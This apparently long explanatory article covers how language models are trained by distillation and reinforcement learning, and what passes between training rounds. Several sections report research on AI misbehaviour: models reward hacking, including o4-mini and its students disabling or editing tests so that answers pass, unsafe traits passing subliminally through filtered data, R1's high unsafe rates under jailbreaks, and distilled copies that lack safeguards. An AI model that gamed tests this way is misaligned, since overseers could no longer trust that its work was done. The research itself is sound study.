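On-policy distillation avoids it by training on the student's text. The student answers a question. The teacher then reads the answer and computes, at every position, the probability it would give to each possible next token. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, a paper from Xiaomi and Peking University, use a loss that for a single answer comes to

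$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_t, \qquad D_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y$ is an answer that the student wrote, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. $D_t$ is the reverse KL divergence, computed one token at a time. Training lowers the average of $L$ over many questions.

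The loss depends on how the teacher would continue the student's text at each position, so computing it requires the teacher's token probabilities. The teacher's own answers don't contain this information, and estimating it from text alone would require sampling the teacher many times at every position. For an answer of 6,000 tokens, 100 samples per position would take 600,000 requests and would still miss most tokens with a probability well below 1%. In this form, the two models also need the same vocabulary, because the loss compares them token by token.

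The cheapest version looks only at the token that the student actually wrote. The training code can then be ordinary RL code with a different advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student gave its token a probability of 50%. If the teacher gives the same token 90%, the advantage is $\log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59$, and if the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is $\log(0.05/0.5) = -2.30$. Each token therefore gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in an answer, including the harmless tokens in a wrong answer.

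The student also needs only one answer per question, since there is no group average to compute. Even if that answer is wrong, its tokens still provide a training signal, so on-policy distillation doesn't have GRPO's problem with questions the model never solves.

But the signal measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. A valid step gets a negative advantage if the teacher would rarely take it. The formula also doesn't account for what follows a token, so a token with high probability under the teacher gets a positive advantage even if it starts a line of reasoning that fails.

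A single token gives a noisy estimate of the sum over the vocabulary, so some developers sum over only the teacher's $k$ most probable tokens. This truncated loss needs a correction, because it can reward the student for moving away from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives its top two tokens 60% and 30%, and the sum covers only those two. If the student gives them 22% and 11%, the loss is about −0.33, which is lower than the 0 it would get for matching the teacher exactly, so training would push the student towards tokens outside the list. Ma and colleagues add $\pi_T(v) - \pi_\theta(v)$ to each term, which makes every term positive unless the two probabilities are equal. In the example, the loss becomes about +0.24.

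DeepSeek uses the full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the single-token version has high variance and often makes training unstable. Storing 128,000 values for every token of every answer would take too much memory, so DeepSeek stores the output of the teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed. For a model as wide as V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, that output has 7,168 values per token, about an eighteenth as many.

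Xiaomi's experiments don't show the same instability. Ma and colleagues compared the single-token version with one using the top 64 tokens on a 30-billion-parameter model, and the two runs were almost identical throughout training. The teachers were very similar to the student, which reduces the noise. DeepSeek's much larger models and longer answers may explain why the two laboratories' results differ.

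### Specialists teaching a generalist

DeepSeek changed its pipeline twice after R1. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it trained a specialist for each domain by RL and then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' answers, according to Ma and colleagues. *DeepSeek-V4* adds that the V3.2 pipeline also included a stage of mixed RL, on several domains at once. This order still resembles one of R1's rounds, with several teachers instead of one.

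For V4, DeepSeek kept the specialists but replaced the mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation. Each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO with prompts and rewards for its own domain. DeepSeek then distills more than ten specialists into one student, which learns from the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems, from the coding specialist on programming tasks, and so on. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for V4's three levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties on length.

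RL has therefore moved from the end of the pipeline to the middle. DeepSeek argues that this avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed RL or with merging the specialists' weights, but its description of the method includes no scores from a direct comparison.

Training for GLM-5, the successor to GLM-4.5, also ends with on-policy distillation, but for another reason. Its developer runs several RL stages in sequence, each with a different objective, and according to *GLM-5* (2026), the model can gradually lose skills from earlier stages while it trains on later ones. The developer therefore uses the final checkpoints of those earlier stages as teachers, with questions from each teacher's RL training set and the single-token advantage described above. The teachers don't have to be better than the student overall, as long as they have the skills it has lost.

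Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion parameters, follows an order much like V4's. Xiaomi fine-tunes the base model on a broad dataset, then uses RL to train five separate copies of the fine-tuned model, one each for mathematics, coding, instruction following, software engineering and tool use. The student starts from the same fine-tuned model and learns from all five specialists. Like R1, it starts with none of its teachers' RL weight changes and acquires their behaviour only through distillation.

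On the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues report, the student nearly always matches the relevant specialist:

| Benchmark | SFT checkpoint | Specialist | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
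| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with it, and notes that most implementations choose the teacher for each question by the question's label.

### Is distillation better than mixed reinforcement learning?

Ma and colleagues tested several ways of combining skills on the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all starting from one SFT checkpoint. The table shows how much of the gap between that checkpoint and the specialists each method closed, calculated from the paper's benchmark scores. At 100%, the combined model is as good as the specialist.

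| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from specialists | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Mixed RL | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Merging weights by task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| RL on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

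Task arithmetic adds the specialists' weight changes to the shared checkpoint, instead of averaging their weights.

On-policy distillation ranks first, but in raw scores it leads mixed RL by only 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. The software engineering lead is eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each run once, which is well within sampling error. The evidence against training on one domain after another is stronger. The model trained this way learned mathematics second, and its mathematics score fell while it trained on software engineering, which is the kind of loss that GLM-5's final stage is meant to repair.

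Distillation also took fewer samples. The student reached its specialist's level after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But the three specialists had already used about 500,000 sampled answers in total, roughly as many as the whole mixed RL run, so the complete pipeline doesn't save computation. Its advantages are organisational, since teams can work in parallel and a failed run sets back only one specialist.

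*Open-MOPD* (2026), however, reports that skills transferred very unevenly to a 3-billion-parameter student, even when every question went to the right teacher. It attributes this to the number of tokens in each domain. If the loss counts all tokens equally, a domain with long answers gets most of the training. With R1's average lengths of 6,094 tokens for mathematics and 1,420 for general tasks, an equal number of questions from the two domains would give mathematics 81% of the tokens. The formula from Ma and colleagues divides by the length of each answer, so a long answer counts no more than a short one. This may be one reason their results were more even.

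### Stronger teachers and second rounds

A stronger teacher can make on-policy distillation worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and more capable model. The student then averaged 48.6% on the two mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.0% at the SFT checkpoint and 58.4% with its own specialist as teacher. In the version that used the top 64 tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%.

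At the start of training, the student differed much more from the larger model than from the specialist, with a reverse KL divergence per token of about 0.19 compared with 0.04. The larger model assigned low probability to most of what the student wrote, so the student learned mainly what to avoid and got little guidance on what to write instead. SFT on a teacher's text doesn't have this problem, since the text shows what to write. This may be why Qwen3-VL's smaller models learn from their teachers' answers before starting on-policy distillation.

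There is also a way to use a less similar teacher directly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called Δ-MOPD, which passes on only what the teacher's later training changed. The target is

$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{student, start}} + (z_{\text{teacher}} - z_{\text{teacher, start}})$$

where $z$ stands for the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. If both models started from the same checkpoint, the two starting terms cancel and the student simply learns to match the teacher. Otherwise, the developer needs the teacher's starting checkpoint as well, which is seldom available outside the company that trained it.

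Ma and colleagues also tried a second round. They took the distilled student, trained new specialists from it by RL in mathematics and instruction following, and distilled these into the student again. On the scale where the SFT checkpoint is 0 and the first specialists are 100%, the results were:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Student after the first round | 94% |
| New specialists | 103% |
| Student after the second round | 99% |

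The second round helped, but the student kept only about half of the new specialists' gain. The student's raw scores rose by 0.8 points in mathematics and 1.7 in instruction following. The paper doesn't compare this with training the first specialists for longer before distilling them, so the gain could come from the extra RL rather than from adding a second round.

### Reinforcement learning after the specialists

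A student trained only to imitate its teachers is unlikely to surpass them. A final RL stage removes this limit because the reward doesn't depend on any teacher. Nemotron-Cascade 2, for example, continues with domain-specific RL after distillation. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested a final RL stage on Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters.

The team collected 193,027 questions with checkable answers in three domains: mathematics, science and logic problems with images; perception tasks such as reading charts and counting objects; and questions about videos. It trained one teacher per domain using GSPO, a variant of GRPO that averages the probability ratio over a whole answer before clipping it. It then distilled the three teachers into a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B, comparing probabilities on the teacher's top 32 tokens. Finally, it ran mixed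 RL on the same questions.

For comparison, the team ran mixed RL on Qwen3.5-9B both directly and after SFT on 1.35 million reasoning traces. The table shows average accuracy on 21 benchmarks, with eight answers per question.

| Training | Image problems | Perception | Video | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5-9B) | 70.0 | 78.9 | 53.4 | 69.4 |
| SFT | 63.4 | 77.7 | 58.8 | 67.7 |
| SFT, then mixed RL | 73.8 | 80.4 | 62.1 | 73.5 |
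| Mixed RL | 74.9 | 80.8 | 63.4 | 74.4 |
| Three separate RL teachers | 76.7 | 81.2 | 63.4 | 75.2 |
| Distillation from those teachers | 76.6 | 81.4 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| Distillation, then mixed RL | 77.1 | 81.9 | 64.1 | 75.9 |

The distilled student matches its three teachers and scores 0.8 points above mixed RL. Most of that lead comes from the image problems, and the student is slightly behind on video. The final RL stage then adds 0.7 points, with gains in all three domains.

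These gains are consistent but small. The full recipe also used its questions to train the teachers, to distil them and in the final RL stage, whereas mixed RL used its questions in only one stage. The comparison again lacks a longer run of plain RL, which might have closed some or all of the 1.5-point gap.

SFT had a larger, harmful effect, lowering the overall score by 1.7 points and the We-Math benchmark score from 74.8 to 34.3. RL recovered most of the loss, but the models that had gone through SFT still scored lower than those that hadn't. When the team repeated the full recipe with teachers that had gone through SFT before RL, the final model scored 74.8 instead of 75.9.

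A cold start makes sense for a base model that can't yet reason at length. Qwen3.5-9B could already do so before SFT, which cut its reasoning on the image problems from about 23,000 characters to 3,500. The training traces may have contributed to this drop, since the model that wrote them already had the correct answer and could go straight to it without showing how to search for it.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared two sources for these traces. On image problems, a model trained on Qwen3.5-9B's own traces scored 63.4%, while one trained on traces from a newer, stronger Qwen model scored 60.6%. Scores differed little in the other two domains. As with Xiaomi's mathematics teacher, the source's similarity to the student mattered at least as much as its strength.

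One more experiment concerned which questions to use in the final RL stage. The team tested this on the student whose teachers had gone through SFT:

| Questions used | Number | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| No further RL | 0 | 74.2 |
| All | 193,027 | 74.8 |
| Solved in 1 to 7 of 8 attempts | 56,713 | 74.6 |
| Solved in 0 to 4 of 8 attempts | 60,863 | 74.1 |

For 71% of the questions, the student's attempts were either all correct or all wrong. Dropping these questions barely hurt performance, as GRPO's arithmetic would suggest, since a question gives no signal when every attempt earns the same reward. But keeping only the harder questions removed the gain. Many of these probably gave no signal because the student never solved them, though the paper doesn't report how many.

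### Combining both methods in one loss

A developer can apply distillation and RL at the same time. The simplest way, used by KDRL, is to keep GRPO's drift penalty but measure drift from the teacher instead of from a reference copy of the student. The developer then has to balance the reward, which pulls the student towards correct answers, against the penalty, which pulls it towards the teacher.

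Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, compared on-policy distillation, RL and an equal mix of the two losses. With distillation alone, the student improved quickly and then levelled off or declined, while with RL alone it improved slowly but for longer. The mix also led to a decline late in training. The researchers suggest that distillation quickly brings the student close to the teacher and then holds it there, so the reward can't move it much further.

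Their alternative uses the teacher only to divide credit among the tokens of a successful answer. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, divided by the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole answer. If three tokens have ratios of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.32 and the weights are 2.5, 1.3 and 0.3. The first two tokens get extra credit even though the teacher gives all three a lower probability than the student does. Wrong answers keep their ordinary GRPO advantage, because weighting them the same way would give the largest penalties to the tokens with the highest teacher-to-student ratios.

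With this method, Qwen3-4B's average score on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 59.0%, 3.0 points higher than with on-policy distillation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 ended 4.7 points higher than with on-policy distillation. Its teacher here was a version of Qwen3-8B, which reasons in a rather different style, so the method may help most when teacher and student differ.

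Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, change the clipping instead. GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move from its old value $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Their method measures the change from a mixture of the old value and the teacher's:

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\alpha}\;\pi_T^{1-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary GRPO. (The paper's text gives $\alpha = 0$ for that case, which contradicts its formula.) With a clipping limit of 1.2, GRPO lets a token in a correct answer rise from an old probability of 10% to 12% before clipping removes any further gain. With $\alpha = 0.5$, if the teacher gives the token 40%, the mixture is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.4} = 20\%$ and the limit becomes 24%. If the teacher gives it only 2.5%, the mixture is 5% and the limit is 6%. The token is already above that limit,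 so the correct answer doesn't make it any more probable.

Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 2.5 to 6.6 points over GRPO in mathematics. They also found that KDRL raised pass@32 more than pass@1, which fits the earlier pass@k comparisons of distillation and RL.

Both papers tested models with at most 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, MiMo-V2-Flash and Qwen3-VL keep distillation and RL in separate stages. This is easier to manage because a developer can adjust the RL for one specialist without rebalancing it against a teacher.

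### Rounds across model generations

The alternation can continue after a model is released, as it did between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek distilled reasoning from one of its R1-series models into V3, including R1's patterns of checking and reflecting on its work, while controlling the style and length of V3's answers. R1 came out a month later, and its training relied on V3's SFT data and on edits and judgements made by V3. The R1-series model used to train V3 was therefore probably an earlier version than the released R1.

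The weights of V3-Base were the only thing all these models shared, and everything else passed from one model to another as text or judgements about text.

Qwen uses earlier models to prepare data for pre-training as well as post-training. Qwen2.5-VL models, from the previous generation, wrote image captions for Qwen3-VL's pre-training data and scored candidate answers for its SFT dataset. The pre-training data also included reasoning data from Qwen3 and more than 12 million image problems with long traces that the team took from what it calls a strong reasoning model and then filtered. In contrast, DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books.

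Unlike DeepSeek with V3-Base, a developer that restarts from a base model like Qwen3-VL's therefore keeps whatever that model learned from its predecessors' traces during pre-training. A company can also retire a teacher model and still use its answers, or a grader built from it, to train several later models.

### The stage orders compared

The table sets out the main recipes, with R1 for comparison. It omits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose leading models are closed. All the recipes come from developers that release model weights, so they may not be typical of the industry.

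| Model | Order of stages | Who teaches | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT → RL → SFT → RL | R1-Zero, then the model from the first RL stage | The base model, both times |
| Qwen3-VL (smaller models) | SFT → SFT on teachers' answers → on-policy distillation → RL | Stronger models | Each smaller model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | RL for each specialist → SFT on their answers → mixed RL | Domain specialists | One general model |
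| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT and RL for each specialist → on-policy distillation | More than ten specialists | One general model |
| GLM-5 | SFT → several RL stages → on-policy distillation | Final checkpoints of earlier stages | The model from the RL stages |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SFT → RL for each specialist → on-policy distillation | Specialists in five areas | The shared SFT checkpoint |
| M3OPD-Reasoner | RL for each specialist → on-policy distillation → mixed RL | Three specialists | Qwen3.5-9B, from which the specialists also started |

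## What else passes from one round to the next?

The mathematics traces in R1's second SFT dataset average about 6,000 tokens. A rule that compares final answers checks only the last few tokens, but SFT trains the next model on all of them. A trace that passes the check can therefore teach that model a fault along with the solution.

### Wrong reasoning with a right answer

A model can reach the right answer through a bad argument. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) sorts the errors in such arguments into skipped steps, unjustified assumptions, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. In one example, a model got the right answer after assuming three values of an unknown function without giving a reason.

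The risk depends on how easy the answer is to guess and how hard the problem is. Suppose a model either solves a problem properly or picks an answer at random. The table shows what share of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

| Chance of a proper solution | Four options | 1,000 possible answers, as in AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 9% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.01% |

The pattern should roughly hold for real models, even though they don't guess at random. A correct answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems, which are the ones developers most want traces for. Multiple-choice questions, which made up 22,000 of R1's listed RL prompts, are especially easy to answer correctly with unsound reasoning.

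Measured rates vary with the choice of questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of 237 traces had a correct answer but contained a reasoning error. In 22 of these, the error didn't undermine the argument for the answer, in some cases because the model corrected it later in the trace. The other two, 0.8% of all traces, lacked a valid argument. The paper presents these two as illustrations, not as an estimate of how common such failures are.

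*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives much higher rates, from 4 in 29 for GPT-5-thinking to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. But another model had answered all 32 of its questions correctly only through flawed reasoning, so these rates are a poor guide to an ordinary dataset. Yue and colleagues' hand check of rarely solved GSM8K problems also suggests that most correct answers to word problems aren't pure luck.

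Filtering can still make flawed reasoning more common in the next model. Suppose 45% of a model's responses reach the correct answer through sound reasoning, 5% reach it through flawed reasoning, and 50% are wrong. After the filter removes the wrong responses, those with flawed reasoning make up 10% of the training data, twice their share of the original output. RL that uses the same check doesn't correct this.

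### Reward hacks

R1's documented case of reward hacking involved the reward model for helpfulness. According to the supplements to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces fell. The model was learning to produce what the reward model scored highly at the expense of its programming ability, so DeepSeek limited training on preference rewards to 400 steps.

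The order of R1's stages also limited how far this hack could spread. Dev2, which generated the reasoning traces for the large SFT dataset, had trained only with rule-based rewards, so the six small models couldn't have learned the hack from those traces. A developer who used the final R1 as a teacher would have had less protection against it.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students inherit hacks from filtered traces. In its task, a model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another. It can edit both, so it can either solve the problem or change the test to make any answer pass. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and never used that check in training.

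Of about 16,000 traces collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, 15,599 passed the test and were kept. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. Most got through because the filter used the same test that the hacks had defeated. O4-mini tended to cheat when it couldn't find a solution.

When the team applied GRPO directly to eight models, two learned to hack. The team then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered traces before RL. All six started RL with a hacking rate near zero, but some soon hacked most of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate of 96.3% when it always chose its most probable token, and 85.0% when it sampled at temperature 1. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

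The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain such a rapid rise, since a single reward hack among failed attempts gets the same large advantage as a rare genuine solution.

The main comparison is between models with and without any SFT, so SFT itself might have made some of the difference. To control for this, a second experiment kept the dataset at 2,000 traces and changed only the share of hacks. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19%. With 10% or 20%, both it and a coding model of the same size reached about 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at every ratio, but more slowly with fewer hacks in the dataset.

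The students may also have copied the type of hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained on o4-mini's traces, nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through RL alone, changed the target number instead. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

A developer who tested the SFT model would have found almost no hacking, because the problem appeared only after RL. Checking the traces with a second test that the teacher couldn't edit would have caught these hacks, but most real tasks don't have a test that is so exact and easy to run.

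On-policy distillation has a related weakness, and it usually has no answer filter. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranked a student's answers by how strongly the teacher's token probabilities favoured them. The favoured answers were more often correct with one teacher but less often correct with Qwen3-4B. Training with Qwen3-4B amplified rare, pathological answers because the teacher scored them highly, and two larger Qwen3 teachers led to a similar failure. Repetitive text may be part of the reason, since any language model assigns a very high probability to the next repetition of a phrase that has already repeated several times.

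### Hidden traits

A reader can find a flawed argument or a disabled test in a trace, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a model a trait, for example with the instruction "You love owls", and use it as the teacher.
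2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a student trained on lists from a teacher without the trait.

The first student often names the teacher's favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also used code and reasoning traces as training data, and tested whether a general tendency towards harmful behaviour transfers, as a preference for an animal does.

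Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the effect, though unevenly, in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Their students trained on 10,000 examples. One Qwen student gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of completions, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But fine-tuning made students name some animals less often, and a Mistral model showed almost no effect. A simple classifier could barely tell the teacher's number lists from the control lists.

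A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the trait comes from a small change $\delta$ to the base model's weights $\theta_0$. Near $\theta_0$, the student's average loss on the teacher's answers is, up to a constant,

$$L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_0 - \delta)^{\top} F\, (\theta - \theta_0 - \delta)$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the answers to these prompts. Starting from $\theta_0$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta F \delta$. The component of this step along the teacher's change is proportional to $\delta^{\top} F \delta$, which is never negative. So even on unrelated prompts, the student tends to move towards the teacher. A student with a different base model has different weights, in which $\delta$ has no particular meaning. The calculation assumes small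 changes and doesn't tell us whether the trait will be strong enough to notice.

Experiments mostly support the shared-base condition. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model trained to count letters, which it did with 97.6% accuracy. A student with the same base improved at letter counting after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it stayed far below the teacher. A control student remained at the base model's level of 26.6%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored about the same as its control, at 9.5% and 9.3% respectively.

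There are exceptions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models. Transfer is stronger when the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of listing numbers, but other researchers have traced this to faint clues that remain in the text after filtering.

The training method matters too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues found the same with small datasets. After training on 25,800 examples from a teacher that favored cats, a student named the cat 3% of the time if all its weights were trained, and 87% of the time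 if only the smallest possible add-on was trained. But with 500,000 distinct examples, training all the weights also transferred the trait strongly.

The restart in R1's training meets the shared-base condition, because Dev2, which generated most of Dev3's training data, descends from the same base model that Dev3 started from. The dataset of about 800,000 examples is also larger than the one that was sufficient in Feng and colleagues' experiment. It's reasonable to infer from these experiments on other models that some of Dev2's unintended traits could have reached R1 through the text alone. Nobody has shown that this happened, and training on long reasoning traces on many subjects may have quite different effects from training on lists of numbers.

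The same reasoning applies to MiMo-V2-Flash and M3OPD-Reasoner, because their students start from the same checkpoint as their specialist teachers. However, Feng and colleagues leave open how these effects carry over to on-policy methods. DeepSeek's six small models are built on Qwen and Llama, so they are less exposed to hidden signals, but they can still learn any trait visible in the text.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. After fine-tuning with Qwen's default system prompt, one student named the wolf 50% of the time with that prompt and 13% without it. This dependence probably offers little protection, since developers tend to use the same prompt format in training and in the finished product.

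Better filtering doesn't seem to be a reliable remedy. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour passed to students through filtered records of an agent's work. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this happened even though the filter kept most of the data. Another approach is to remove the parts of the training data estimated to influence the student most. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), training on the parts rated least influential sometimes transferred the trait as much as training on a random selection. Restarting from a different base model would probably help more, but few developers have a second one of equal quality.

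### Safeguards

Useful behaviour can also get lost between rounds. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), models distilled from Claude without permission lack necessary safeguards and are unlikely to retain Claude's. Anthropic gives no test results for this claim.

A student trained on correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems may not learn to refuse harmful requests, because those problems give the teacher no reason to refuse and so the dataset contains no refusals. The student's response to a harmful request would then depend mostly on the model it started from. DeepSeek trained five of its six small models from base models and the sixth from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. DeepSeek published reasoning scores for all six but no safety scores.

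Starting from an assistant model gives only partial protection. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning chat models on harmless instructions made them more likely to answer harmful requests. But fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. In the subliminal learning reproduction, the Qwen control student was trained on number lists or chess moves from an unmodified copy of itself, and it declined questions about politicians roughly as often as before.

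DeepSeek did test the safety of R1 itself. It wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as crime and discrimination, then asked them again with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's safety training. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 |
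| DeepSeek-V3 with external filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with external filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

R1 was less safe than V3 on direct questions and far less safe against jailbreaks, despite the safety reward in its last stage. The two models share a base model, so the difference comes from later training. DeepSeek's stage-by-stage scores include no safety benchmark, so it isn't clear which stage caused the difference or how much the safety reward helped. The result doesn't apply to every reasoning model, since o1 did much better, although its scores include whatever external filters OpenAI uses.

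DeepSeek's filter checks for risky keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review. Most of R1's protection against jailbreaks comes from this filter, which is separate from the model's weights, so someone who downloads R1 doesn't get it. DeepSeek's written conclusions partly obscure this by describing R1 as exceptionally good at handling questions about illegal behaviour, which is true only with the filter on. Without it, 28.9% of R1's answers in that category were unsafe, compared with 17.3% of V3's.

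A developer can add safeguards to a distilled model by including harmful requests and the teacher's refusals in the SFT dataset. Refusals are text, so the student can learn them like any other response. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek did something similar by using Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

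Safeguards can also be added after distillation. In 2025, the STAR-1 project took models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and fine-tuned them on 1,000 safety examples. Its researchers reported that performance improved by an average of 40% on four safety benchmarks and fell by about 1% on reasoning tasks. So a distilled model usually lacks the teacher's safeguards only if its developer leaves them out, which is a realistic concern when the developer wants just the teacher's abilities.

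### Degradation over many rounds

Repeated training on model output can make models worse even if no teacher has a particular fault. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text from the one before. The models became steadily worse at predicting real text, an effect researchers call model collapse.

Sampling alone can cause part of it. Suppose a model uses a certain method in 1% of its answers. A sample of 100 answers will miss that method 37% of the time, and a student that copies the sample exactly will never use it. Let $H$ be the chance that two random answers use different methods. If each round draws $n$ answers and the next model copies their proportions, the expected value after $t$ rounds is

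$$\mathbb{E}[H_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{t} H_0$$

With 100 answers per round, variety falls by 1% each round. With four, it falls by 25% each round, so 42% is left after three rounds. Real student models also learn methods from other problems, which should slow the loss.

Checking the answers changes the outcome because it adds information the model didn't have. In the earlier example with approaches A, B and C, keeping every correct answer removes C, which fails, and raises A from 60% to 86% and B from 10% to 14%. One RL update, by contrast, lowered B's share slightly. Filtered SFT keeps the ratio of A to B the same on average, so it prevents errors from building up without favouring the common method, provided the sample is large enough to include B.

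But a check can't bring back a method that has disappeared or remove faults it doesn't measure. Fresh data helps with both. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, proved that in linear regression the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replaces the old, but never exceeds about 1.65 times its first-round value if new data is added to the old. *CUA-Master* accumulates data across rounds.

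Collapse was not very likely in R1's pipeline, which had only two rounds, checked most of its reasoning data and restarted from a base model pre-trained mainly on human text. Restarting offers less protection when the base model, like Qwen3-VL's, learned from earlier models' traces in pre-training.

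## What would someone copying a stronger model do with such a pipeline?

Most of the developers described so far owned their teachers or could download the weights. In unauthorised distillation, the copier has its own base model and computers, but it can only send requests to the stronger model and keep the replies, as a customer can. It can't see the weights or the training data, and providers of closed models tend to return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the same situation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*. The brief adds that the copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing power it has for training.

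Security researchers call this organisation the attacker, although distillation isn't illegal in itself, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV. The dispute is mainly about contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models.

### What outside access allows

The stronger model's replies are text, so the attacker can use them for SFT. The attacker can also ask the stronger model to grade answers from the model being trained, then use the grades as rewards in RL. This extends RL to tasks whose answers no program can check.

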